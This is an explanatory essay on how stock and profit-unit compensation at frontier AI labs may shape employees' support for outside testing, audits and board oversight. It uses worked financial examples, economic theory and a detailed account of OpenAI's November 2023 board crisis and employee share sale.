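# Employee equity and independent scrutiny of AI labs

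## What do AI lab employees own, and what is independent scrutiny?

Frontier AI labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Many researchers and governments want outsiders to examine these companies and their models for dangers such as a model being stolen or helping with cyberattacks. Some writers on AI governance look to the labs' own staff to push for this, since staff know what goes on inside and are hard to replace. But staff usually own part of their employer, and outside scrutiny could lower the value of their stake.

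### Salary, equity and the wait for cash

AI lab employees receive a salary and equity, which is an ownership stake in the company or a contractual claim on its profits that works like one. Salaries are high by ordinary standards. Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that many roles at OpenAI start above $200,000. Equity is the larger part of the pay. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fore cites. Google, the nearest comparison among large technology start-ups, paid about a sixth of that before it went public, adjusted for inflation. Labs also offer equity to staff who aren't researchers. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, and the advert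 promised equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

Equity comes in several legal forms. A share is a unit of ownership in the company. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted (the exercise price), so it makes money only if the share price rises above that. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they meet certain conditions, usually working at the company for a set time.

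Earning equity by serving that time is called vesting. On the standard schedule, a grant vests over four years. Nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the grant vests at once. This threshold is called the cliff. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, reported that OpenAI had dropped the cliff to compete for scarce engineers, so new hires earn equity from their first day. Vested equity belongs to the employee, who normally forfeits the rest on resigning.

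The value of an employee's equity depends on the company's valuation, the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for part of it. A listed company's valuation changes by the second, but a private company's changes only when a new group of investors agrees on a price, so employees have to guess it in between. Liquidity, the ability to turn shares into cash, is also lower at private labs. Google DeepMind employees who hold shares in its listed parent, Alphabet, can sell them almost freely, while staff at a private lab have to wait for the company to arrange a sale or to list.

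AI lab employees usually sell their shares through a tender offer, in which investors or the company itself buy them at a set price. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 roughly 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell up to $1.6 billion of their holdings to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a unit, but only units issued more than two years earlier qualified. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that Anthropic set similar limits when it bought back staff shares at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Employees needed two years' service and could sell no more than 20 percent of their holdings, up to $2 million each. The company therefore decides who may sell, how much and when.

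An example shows how these rules combine. Anthropic's 2024 options had an average exercise price of $1.30, and the company priced its late 2026 listing at $83 a share, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Suppose a new employee received 10,000 of those options late in 2024, on the standard four-year schedule. Two years later, half have vested, and at $83 a share the gain on that half is $408,500 before tax. The employee was too new to take part in the buyback at a $61.5 billion valuation. Even after the listing, staff other than the founders may sell only 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. The employee must stay until late 2028 for the other half, worth the same at that price, to vest in full. For most of this period, the employee has a large gain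 on paper but little cash from it, and anything that moves the company's valuation changes that gain.

### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI's staff held a right to capped returns instead of options. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and a way to offer recruits equity, as start-ups do. It described its solution in a public post (OpenAI, 2019): a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return at most $100 million. OpenAI negotiated the limits separately with each holder and gave no figure for staff.

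The nonprofit's board controlled the capped-profit company, under rules meant to keep directors' financial interests from influencing its decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote when the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The company's operating agreement also gave the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", in a clause quoted by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring. All employees signed paperwork accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

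Under this arrangement, OpenAI paid its people in profit participation units (PPUs) instead of ordinary shares. PPUs were claims on the company's future profits. Sherwood News compared them to "profit interest units", an existing form of equity-like pay, and noted that OpenAI's investors had also bought a right to share in profits. Because OpenAI had no profits to share, a PPU was in practice worth whatever a buyer in the next tender offer would pay. Press reports often call the units "stock" because staff sold them like shares.

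This structure was in force in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned and the directors resigned. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the company had completed a reorganisation in October 2025 that left the nonprofit in control. The reorganisation removed the profit caps, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and OpenAI's *Our structure* states that every holder now owns the same type of traditional stock. OpenAI employees can therefore gain from growth without the limit that applied, at least on paper, to PPU holders.

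### What counts as independent scrutiny

Independent scrutiny is the examination of a lab by people the lab does not control. The case for it starts from a conflict of interest, because a company that wants to release a model quickly also judges whether the model is safe enough to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Forms of outside scrutiny differ in what the outsiders see and in what they can force a company to do.

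External pre-deployment testing is the narrowest form of independent scrutiny. An outside body tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its public release. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, do this, and Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' tests found safety problems which developers then fixed before release. The testers' independence is limited, however, because labs generally grant access to non-public material under private contracts and can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the testers may publish. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that testers who see only a model's outputs tend to miss risks, while deeper access raises security worries for the developer.

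An audit covers the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing what a system or an organisation does. An auditor would examine how the lab uses its own unreleased models, read records of how managers reached safety decisions, and interview staff. Employees would therefore be witnesses in an audit, whatever they thought of it as owners. Little of this exists yet. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest,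 and judge the top two not yet feasible.

Regulation can give independent scrutiny legal force. Brundage and colleagues see audits as a complement to regulation, because auditors need standards to check against and companies need a strong reason to meet them. They also want a body with government-approved standards to oversee auditors, like the one the United States has for accountants who audit listed companies. The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards agency, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both call for independent external assessors under certain conditions, but the NIST profile is voluntary guidance and companies choose whether to sign the EU code.

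The last form of scrutiny, board oversight, happens inside the company. It is the power of directors to question, overrule or dismiss managers, and it counts as independent when the directors have no stake in the profits. OpenAI's 2019 rules aimed at this independence directly, while Anthropic pursues it indirectly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of its listing, describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board. The filing also describes a special class of employee shares that can vote on certain limited matters but carry no economic rights, so an employee's vote on those matters does not grow with the employee's wealth.

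These differences matter because each form of scrutiny puts something different at risk. A week of outside testing may delay a launch. A regulator may impose costs on every competitor, which leaves a lab's relative position much the same. A disinterested board can remove the chief executive or give up profits, and only that company's shareholders bear the loss. An engineer might therefore support one form of scrutiny and oppose another. The November 2023 letter made demands about who should sit on OpenAI's board and who should run the company, so it is strong evidence of how staff reacted to one use of board oversight, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of external testing.

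### How staff can press, and why labs might listen

Employees who want to change what a lab does can argue the point internally, sign an open letter, refuse to work on something, resign, or take information to the press or a regulator. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes these choices using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice (trying to change a bad situation) and exit (leaving it). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave.

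Google employees used most of these methods within a few months in 2018. Staff leaked word of Project Maven, a contract to classify drone video for the US Department of Defense, and signed an open letter after the press reported it, according to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). Belfield counts 3,000 signatures, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which helped to end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. Some staff also left. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 percent of those working in AI had quit a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers generally. Arguments inside a company leave few public traces, so the record probably understates how often staff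 win or lose them in private.

Those Google campaigns opposed particular projects and practices, and none asked for outside inspection. Two Google employees who circulated a letter against a censored search engine for China warned colleagues that "individual employees organizing against the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard". These methods can also serve different purposes. Employees can use a letter backed by a threat of mass resignation to demand an auditor or to get rid of a board.

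Belfield argues that even a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has reason to give way to its staff, because they are scarce. He defines bargaining power as the ability to inflict losses on the other side when talks fail, and to avoid or absorb one's own. An AI lab cannot run with only a few staff, its products need constant upkeep, and replacements are hard to find. Estimates of the worldwide pool of AI specialists at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, partly because people used the term loosely. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had advised researchers to "vote with their feet". Belfield also saw limits to employees' power, including the lack of unions and the wide use of non-disclosure agreements, which can keep people quiet even after they leave. He expected universities to train many more specialists, and did not know whether demand would stay ahead of supply.

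Six years later, demand is evidently still high, at least for the people the leading labs most want. Otherwise OpenAI would not be spending the equivalent of 46 percent of its revenue on stock pay, the share that Fore reports. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) repeats the argument from scarcity, but writes that resistance among AI workers "seems to have lessened in recent years". Hers is a position paper with thin evidence for that remark, and she does not blame equity. Still, if scarcity were the whole story, less resistance would be odd, because staff who are harder to replace ought to be bolder.

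Equity may be what is missing. It affects the second half of Belfield's definition, the cost that employees themselves must absorb. Someone who quits gives up unvested stock, and someone who wins a fight that lowers the company's valuation also lowers the value of their own shares. But a person who has already sold enough shares to live on has less to lose financially by challenging the company. The question is whether ownership makes employees' leverage an unreliable way to get outsiders to check the labs' work, and if so, for which forms of scrutiny and at what point between an employee's first grant and cashing out.

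## How could owning shares make employees welcome or resist scrutiny?

Scrutiny costs a shareholder money if it delays a release or exposes a fault, and saves money if it prevents an incident that would have lowered the company's value. Whether an employee gains or loses overall depends on the length of the delay, the likelihood of the incident, and when the employee can sell. Employees' views of scrutiny also depend on how much they care about people outside the company.

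Companies give staff shares partly to make them think like owners. The reasoning comes from agency theory, which is about people who act on behalf of others with different interests. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) bases its account of the company on these conflicts. An engineer who owns shares bears part of the loss from their own lack of effort, which would otherwise fall entirely on the owners. But outside testing is partly meant to protect the public, and owning shares in a lab does nothing to align an employee's interests with the public's. If equity works as companies intend, employees should come to see audits much as shareholders do.

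### Costs and savings for one shareholder

Scrutiny has drawbacks besides delay. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines reviews in which outsiders check whether a lab follows its own published safety rules. These reviews take up managers' and lawyers' time and can leak secrets. A reviewer may wrongly report a breach and cause bad press. A correct finding can also hurt the lab, because evidence that managers knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue for negligence. But people tend to work more carefully when they expect a check, so a review probably makes a lab follow its rules more closely. It can also reassure customers who handle sensitive data.

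In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an employee holds shares worth $8 million. An outside test would delay a new model, which would cut the company's valuation by 5 percent and cost the employee $400,000. The test would also lower the chance of an incident that halves the valuation, such as the theft of a model, from 4 percent to 2 percent. The employee would lose $4 million in such an incident, so the lower risk is worth $80,000 to them on average. The test would therefore leave the employee $320,000 worse off on average, and on money alone they should oppose it.

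The employee breaks even when the delay costs 1 percent of the valuation, because 1 percent of $8 million is also $80,000. In general:

net gain = stake × (fall in the chance of an incident × share of value the incident would destroy − share of value the delay costs)

The size of the stake doesn't affect the break-even point, because the stake multiplies everything inside the brackets. An employee with $80,000 in shares and a founder with $8 billion both break even at 1 percent. A larger stake strengthens the financial incentive without changing its direction, so other motives have to be stronger to outweigh it.

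Whether shares make an employee welcome or resist a test depends heavily on the employee's beliefs, since nobody knows the true chance of an incident. A worried employee who puts the chance at 20 percent and expects the test to halve it would break even if the delay cost 5 percent of the shares' value. An optimist who puts the chance at 1 percent and also expects the test to halve it would break even at only 0.25 percent. The two could hold identical shares and disagree about the test, and each could be right about their own financial interest given their beliefs.

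The formula also treats a certain loss and a small chance of a large one as equivalent when their averages match. Someone with nearly all their savings in one company may not. People pay more for house insurance than they get back in claims on average, and an employee might likewise give up more than $80,000 to reduce the chance of losing $4 million. This would raise the break-even point above 1 percent, though only an unusually cautious person would accept 5 percent.

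Stock options give employees less reason than shares do to accept scrutiny that causes delay. Chen (2025), in *Employee Stock Options*, a research review for a Swedish government agency, explains that an option's value can rise without limit but stops falling once the share price drops below the exercise price, so options encourage risk-taking. Suppose a share trades at $100 and an employee has an option to buy it at $80, worth $20 if exercised now. If an incident halves the share price, a shareholder loses $50 but the option holder loses only $20. Cutting the chance of that incident by two percentage points is therefore worth $1 to the shareholder and 40 cents to the option holder. The shareholder would break even if the delay lowered the share price by 1 percent, and the option holder if it lowered the price by 0.4 percent. Anthropic's early staff, who can exercise their options for a dollar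 or two a share, are in practice ordinary shareholders. The effect matters more for recent recruits whose exercise price is close to the current share price.

### How the answer changes with the date of sale

Now suppose the employee with $8 million in shares can sell all of them next month. The delay still costs $400,000 if it lowers the price before the sale. But if the 4 percent chance of an incident is spread evenly over two years, very little of it falls within the coming month, and halving the risk for that month is worth only about $3,300. The employee now breaks even if the delay lowers the valuation by about 0.04 percent, so almost any delay would cost them more than the reduced risk is worth.

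If a test exposes a fault that would have come to light next year anyway, an employee who holds their shares for ten years loses little. Without the test, an employee selling next month would have sold at the higher price and left the buyer with the loss.

Scrutiny can also stop a sale. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Abrams (2023) described the deal as "essentially dead" after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The dismissal was board oversight, not an outside test, but it shows that employees about to sell can lose much more than 5 percent. They may lose the whole opportunity, at least until another buyer appears.

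An employee who cannot sell for four years has better reasons to welcome a test. If the risk continues at the same rate, the chance of an incident over four years is about 8 percent. If the test finds a weakness that would have carried over into later models, and repairing it cuts the chance to 4 percent, the repair is worth $160,000 to the employee. The delay may also cost less in the long run, because some revenue is postponed rather than lost. If the valuation recovers all but one percentage point of its fall, the lasting cost to the employee is $80,000, so the employee gains from the test.

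This depends on the recovery, because if rivals permanently win the lab's customers while the model is delayed, the cost stays at $400,000 and the patient shareholder loses too. Shareholders' patience is therefore a stronger argument for rules that bind every lab than for a test that one lab undertakes alone. Homewood and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary reviews may ease the pressure to release untested models if each company can see that its competitors are taking precautions.

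### Employees who care about public harm

The argument so far assumes that employees care only about money. *Exit vs. Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2020) models shareholders who also give some weight to everyone else's welfare. In its example, shareholders vote on whether their company should pollute, and each votes as if their own vote would decide the result. Each shareholder compares the net benefit to society of not polluting, multiplied by how much they care about others, with their own loss on the shares.

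The same invented figures fit this model if the company is worth $400 billion. The delay costs its owners $20 billion and the lower chance of an incident saves them $4 billion, a net loss of $16 billion. Suppose an incident would also do $1 trillion of harm to people outside the company. Lowering its chance by two percentage points prevents $20 billion of that harm on average, so society gains $4 billion after the owners' loss. The employee would lose $320,000, and should support the test if they value a dollar for other people at more than about a hundredth of a cent of their own. A founder who owns 2 percent would lose $320 million, and would have to value that dollar at more than eight cents.

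Broccardo and colleagues likewise conclude that large shareholders and managers with stock options are too reluctant to reduce harm because they bear too much of the cost. They find that small shareholders with diversified investments have the best incentives. Lab employees are somewhere in between, since most own a tiny fraction of the company, but that fraction may be most of their wealth. Employees who plan to give the money away also face this problem, because a lower valuation leaves less for the causes they want to support.

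The result depends a lot on the size of the harm. If an incident would cost outsiders $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, the test prevents only $2 billion of harm on average, and even someone who cares about everybody equally would not accept a $16 billion loss to the owners to run the test. Staff who resist a test may be greedy, or they may think the danger is small. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, and the staff themselves may not know.

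In the model in *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022), speaking up works better than leaving for people who care. Voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling shares or boycotting products does so only if everybody is significantly so. When responsible investors sell, the price falls and selfish investors buy. The paper describes worker boycotts as conceptually similar to consumer boycotts. This suggests that when a worried researcher resigns from a lab, a less worried one may take the job, although the scarcity of such researchers limits this.

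### Why money does not explain a signature

Employees don't usually get a vote on outside testing, and one signature on a letter almost never decides the outcome. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry summarising his theory, Olson (2008) explains that people in a group may all want the same thing and still have no individual reason to work for it, because success benefits everyone, including those who did nothing.

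Suppose staff write a letter asking managers to cancel the test in the example, and success is worth $320,000 to the employee. If one more name raises the letter's chance of success by one in 10,000, signing is worth $32 on average. That is probably too little for anyone to risk a quarrel at work, especially since the employee collects the $320,000 anyway if the letter succeeds without that name.

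The same arithmetic applies to a letter in favour of testing. Signing it lowers the expected value of the signer's shares by about $32, so the effect on the company's valuation is a poor explanation for staff silence about audits. Consequences that fall on the signer alone, such as a manager's displeasure or a lost promotion, are much more plausible explanations.

Olson argues that a group can act in its common interest if it is small enough for each member's effort to visibly affect the result, or if it has selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person took part. A frontier lab with thousands of staff is too large to meet the first condition, so its employees would need selective incentives to act together.

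The sociologist Pamela Oliver worked out how these operate. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, shows that joining pays for an individual when

reward for joining + punishment for staying out > cost of joining − extra gain from one's own contribution

If an employee would pay $500 to avoid the worry that comes with signing a letter, and the signature itself is worth $32, the other two terms must add up to more than $468 for the employee to sign. Either the approval of close colleagues or the fear of being one of the few who refused could easily count for that much.

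In this formula, a reward and a punishment of the same size have the same effect on the person who receives them, but they differ greatly for the people who supply them. The cost of rewards rises with every person who joins, while a threat costs little if everyone complies. Oliver concludes that punishments suit actions that need nearly everyone to take part, and that rewards suit actions that need only a small group. The risk of joining can also change as numbers grow, since the first person to sign a letter takes a bigger risk than the five-hundredth.

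More than nine in ten employees signed the November 2023 letter, a pattern that Oliver associates with punishment, or at least with fear of standing out. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who did not sign, spoke of pressure to do so. However, genuine agreement could also produce near-unanimity.

Equity still matters to this explanation because each shareholder gains a little whenever another person signs, which gives employees a reason to press one another. Homewood and colleagues describe something similar in outside reviews, where employees may tell reviewers less than they know. They cite an experiment in which people who shared a reward behaved dishonestly as a group, and suggest that a rising market value could be such a reward at an AI lab. They also propose remedies, including anonymous reporting, private interviews and whistleblower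 protection.

### The few whose choices move the price

Some employees' decisions do affect the valuation. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2004), Oyer and Schaefer calculated that typical option grants were far too small to make middle managers work harder. In a 2001 draft, they had called the incentive effect trivial for everyone below the top executives in any company with about ten or more workers, but made an exception for employees who can take an action that has a very large effect on the company's value, requires very little from them, and is very hard for the company to observe.

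The person who judges whether a model is safe to release nearly fits that description. Softening a sentence in a risk report takes a minute, may save the company a month's delay, and leaves little trace. An evaluator who holds $8 million in shares and can stop the release faces close to the whole $320,000 loss, rather than one ten-thousandth of it.

*Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that nearly everyone whose job is to raise the alarm at an AI company stands to lose a great deal of money by doing so, and that the company should therefore pay them in cash. One commenter also preferred cash but raised what they thought was the strongest objection. Colleagues may take a warning more seriously from an evaluator who owns shares, because that evaluator gives up money by stopping a release. They may also trust an evaluator whom they see as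 one of them. Another commenter answered that a company should act on the size of the risk, and that if its response depends on how much the warning cost the evaluator, its system for managing risk is already broken.

The second commenter seems right about how a lab should work, but the first has a point about how labs work now. Neither argument helps if the evaluator never gives the warning, which is the danger the post describes. Cost is a weaker objection to the proposal. One commenter estimated that replacing the equity of a thousand mid-level researchers would take an extra $600 million in cash a year, but another pointed out that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risk.

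### Reasons to think equity helps

The best argument for equity is that it makes people care about the company's distant future. Chen notes that vesting over several years encourages a longer view than an annual cash bonus does. One person's effort is also not always too small to matter, because in some kinds of work a single careless act can ruin the whole product. Chen's example is a worker's negligence in assembling an aircraft. A lab's security may be similar, if one engineer's mistake is enough to let a thief copy a model. Shares give every engineer some reason to be careful. They also give staff a reason to want outsiders to look for mistakes, provided that staff expect to hold the shares long enough for a mistake to reduce their value.

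Another argument is that equity attracts people who believe in the company, since candidates who doubt it will prefer a cash salary elsewhere. Oyer and Schaefer found that this kind of sorting explained option grants better than incentives did. A somewhat cautious employee who expects the share price to rise by about 25 percent a year would prefer the options to cash that cost the employer the same. But an employee who joined for the mission, which at several labs includes safety, might not share this optimism about the price. Chen warns that option-heavy pay may draw in people who are too optimistic. If people who are optimistic about the share price are also optimistic about accidents, as seems plausible, then equity draws in people who expect testing to find few problems.

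The last argument is that employees who have already sold most of their shares have less to lose from scrutiny. An employee who sells $6 million of the $8 million in shares and invests the money elsewhere would lose only $80,000 from the test in the example. In Broccardo and colleagues' terms, this employee has become more like the diversified shareholder with the best incentives. The employee can now afford to dissent, but the money doesn't give them a reason to, and they first had to stay long enough to sell.

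Some employees dissent even when it means giving up shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have begun to vest, because he feared that pressure to race would lead labs to skip steps in oversight. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. One resignation is weak evidence of how most employees behave, but it shows that forfeiting equity does not always stop someone who is worried enough.

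### Three tests of a reliable driver

Employees who own shares may therefore support scrutiny in some conditions and oppose it in others. Their pressure should pass three tests before anyone relies on it to bring about scrutiny.

Staff pressure for scrutiny has to work when scrutiny is costly to the company. In the worked example, every shareholder gains from a test whose delay costs less than 1 percent of the valuation. A sensible management would commission that test without being asked, so employee support for it proves little. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of reviews. In the least demanding, an accounting firm carries out a single review, the company only acknowledges that it took place, and no release waits for the result. In the most demanding, accountants and AI specialists examine technical records every year, the company publishes a summary, and certain releases wait until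 the company complies in key areas. Staff pressure matters most if it can get a lab to accept the more demanding kind.

It also has to work without management's approval. Managers who want an outside test can arrange one themselves, so employees who agree with them add little, except perhaps some help against impatient investors. Employee support is most useful when managers object. That is also when signing is most dangerous for employees, and when a company that controls their promotions and share sales has the most reason to use that control.

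Finally, employees have to ask for outside examination specifically. They can win a larger safety team, the end of a military contract or a new chief executive without the company letting outsiders examine anything. Aschenbrenner objected to the November 2023 letter for a similar reason. He agreed that the directors should resign, but the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent. A demand for scrutiny should at least specify who will examine the company, what they may see, and whether a bad result can delay a release.

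## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

In November 2023 OpenAI's employees demanded that the company's directors resign, and within two days most of the directors had agreed to leave. It is the best-known case of staff at a frontier AI lab using their leverage in public. The employees were about to sell shares at the time, but the order of events and the wording of their demands only partly support the idea that they were defending their wealth against scrutiny.

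### The dismissal and the weekend after it

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's nonprofit board announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. The only reason it gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

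Four directors remained. One was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. These three held no OpenAI equity, so they would not lose money on shares if the company's value fell.

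The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chairman but expected him to stay on as OpenAI's president. He resigned the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), three senior colleagues also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

OpenAI's investors had little formal power to reverse the decision. Fortune reported that most of the venture capital firms had bought in through a tender offer in April 2023, which gave them a share of future profits but no control. Some explored suing the directors, though it was unclear on what grounds. Others considered writing down their OpenAI stakes to zero, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. This would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money and seemed designed to put pressure on the board. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft,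 OpenAI's largest investor, spent the weekend working with other investors to get Altman and Brockman rehired.

Altman and Brockman may also have been lobbying staff. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that she and other directors had heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who had long argued for a cautious approach to AI. Just before midnight, Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit. Microsoft would then benefit from Altman's work whether or not OpenAI took him back. By Monday it was also willing to see him return, provided that the directors resigned and OpenAI changed its governance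 so that nothing similar could happen again.

### What the employees wrote

The employees' letter became public on Monday 20 November, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that the way they had removed Altman and Brockman had undermined the mission and the company. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and had negotiated in bad faith with OpenAI's managers. They objected to the replacement of Murati. They wrote that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

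The signatories demanded that all the current directors resign, and that the board appoint "two new lead independent directors, such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" and reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman who had previously sat on OpenAI's board. Otherwise the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They said they would take this step "imminently".

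The threat was credible because staff had other offers too. Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. The directors were still prepared to test whether employees would leave, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The letter's only sentence about safety, "Our work on AI safety and governance shapes global norms," appears in the opening paragraph among the company's achievements. The signatories did not mention outside testing, audits, regulators or their own shares. They complained that the directors had accused Altman without showing them any evidence, but they did not claim that he had been candid with the board.

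The number of signatures grew throughout Monday. An early count, repeated by the news site OODA Loop, was 505. *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* (Vance, Ludlow and Savov) gave about 600 of roughly 770 employees, and *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) gave more than 730. By the end of the day the total was 747 of 770, or 97 percent, according to people with direct knowledge cited in a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried. Other reports put the final figure at 738 or 745. By any of these final figures, at most 32 employees did not sign, and anyone who signed that evening could have read in the press that most of their colleagues already had.

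It is less clear who wrote the letter. On Monday morning, Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft it. Shontell is Fortune's editor-in-chief, but she named neither the firm nor her source, so the claim rests on her word alone. If she was right, people with money in OpenAI helped to choose what staff demanded. Managers must have contributed in any case, since the letter describes their private talks with the directors, which most employees could have heard about only from one side. None of this shows that the signatories disagreed with what they signed.

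### The share sale

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's staff were in the middle of a tender offer to sell shares to a group led by Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's venture firm. The Information's *Thrive Capital to Lead OpenAI Tender Offer* had described a deal that would value OpenAI at $80 billion or more, and later reports put the figure at $86 billion. The previous sale, in spring 2023, had valued the company at $27 billion according to The Information and $29 billion according to Fortune, so the valuation had roughly tripled in about half a year.

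According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2023), the buyers would purchase only existing units, most of them held by employees, so the money would go to the sellers rather than to OpenAI. The Information reported that the group planned to buy up to $1 billion of units, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each. The actual average would have been lower if all of them had sold, because former employees and other investors could sell too.

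To see what the price rise meant for one person, suppose an engineer held units worth $1 million at the spring valuation of $29 billion. If the price of a unit rose in line with the valuation, then at $86 billion:

$1 million × 86 ÷ 29 = about $2.97 million

The engineer gained nearly $2 million in around six months. The units would be worth about $3.19 million at the lower spring valuation of $27 billion.

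How much of this the engineer could sell depended on vesting. An employee whose units had all vested could sell up to the full $2.97 million, if the offer's terms allowed it. An employee halfway through the standard four-year schedule had about $1.48 million vested and the same amount still to earn. Someone who had joined that spring, with a one-year cliff, had nothing to sell yet. But all three would lose about $1.97 million on paper if the valuation fell back to $29 billion, and everything if the units became worthless, as some investors' threatened write-downs implied.

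The dismissal immediately put the sale in doubt. The Information reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected a sale, or expected a lower price. That night the deal appeared safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Monday, after Microsoft had hired both men, Shontell called the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. Thrive was still pressing ahead, assuming he would, but had not yet sent the money. So when staff signed the letter, press reports were tying their sale to its main demand.

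Investors had also been offering blocks of OpenAI's private shares at prices that valued the company above $100 billion. Trading in these blocks stopped on the Friday of the dismissal, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars of deals unfinished, according to the South China Morning Post. A second tender offer, planned for early 2024 so that early investors could sell, was also at risk.

The employees' share sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tender for Employee Shares Is On and Extended to Jan. 5* (2023) reported that by 1 December OpenAI had given holders an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported the completed deal in mid-February. The buyers paid the valuation agreed before the crisis, so the dismissal delayed the sale by some weeks but did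 not lower the price.

### The settlement and the review

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman, and the news spread the next day. The formal changes followed on 29 November. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board.

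The staff got most of what they had asked for. Three of the four directors left, one of the two candidates the staff had suggested joined the board, and Altman came back. It is uncertain how much of this the letter achieved, because Microsoft and the investors were pushing for nearly the same result. The timing suggests the letter mattered, since the directors had spent the weekend resisting the investors and settled the day after most of the staff signed.

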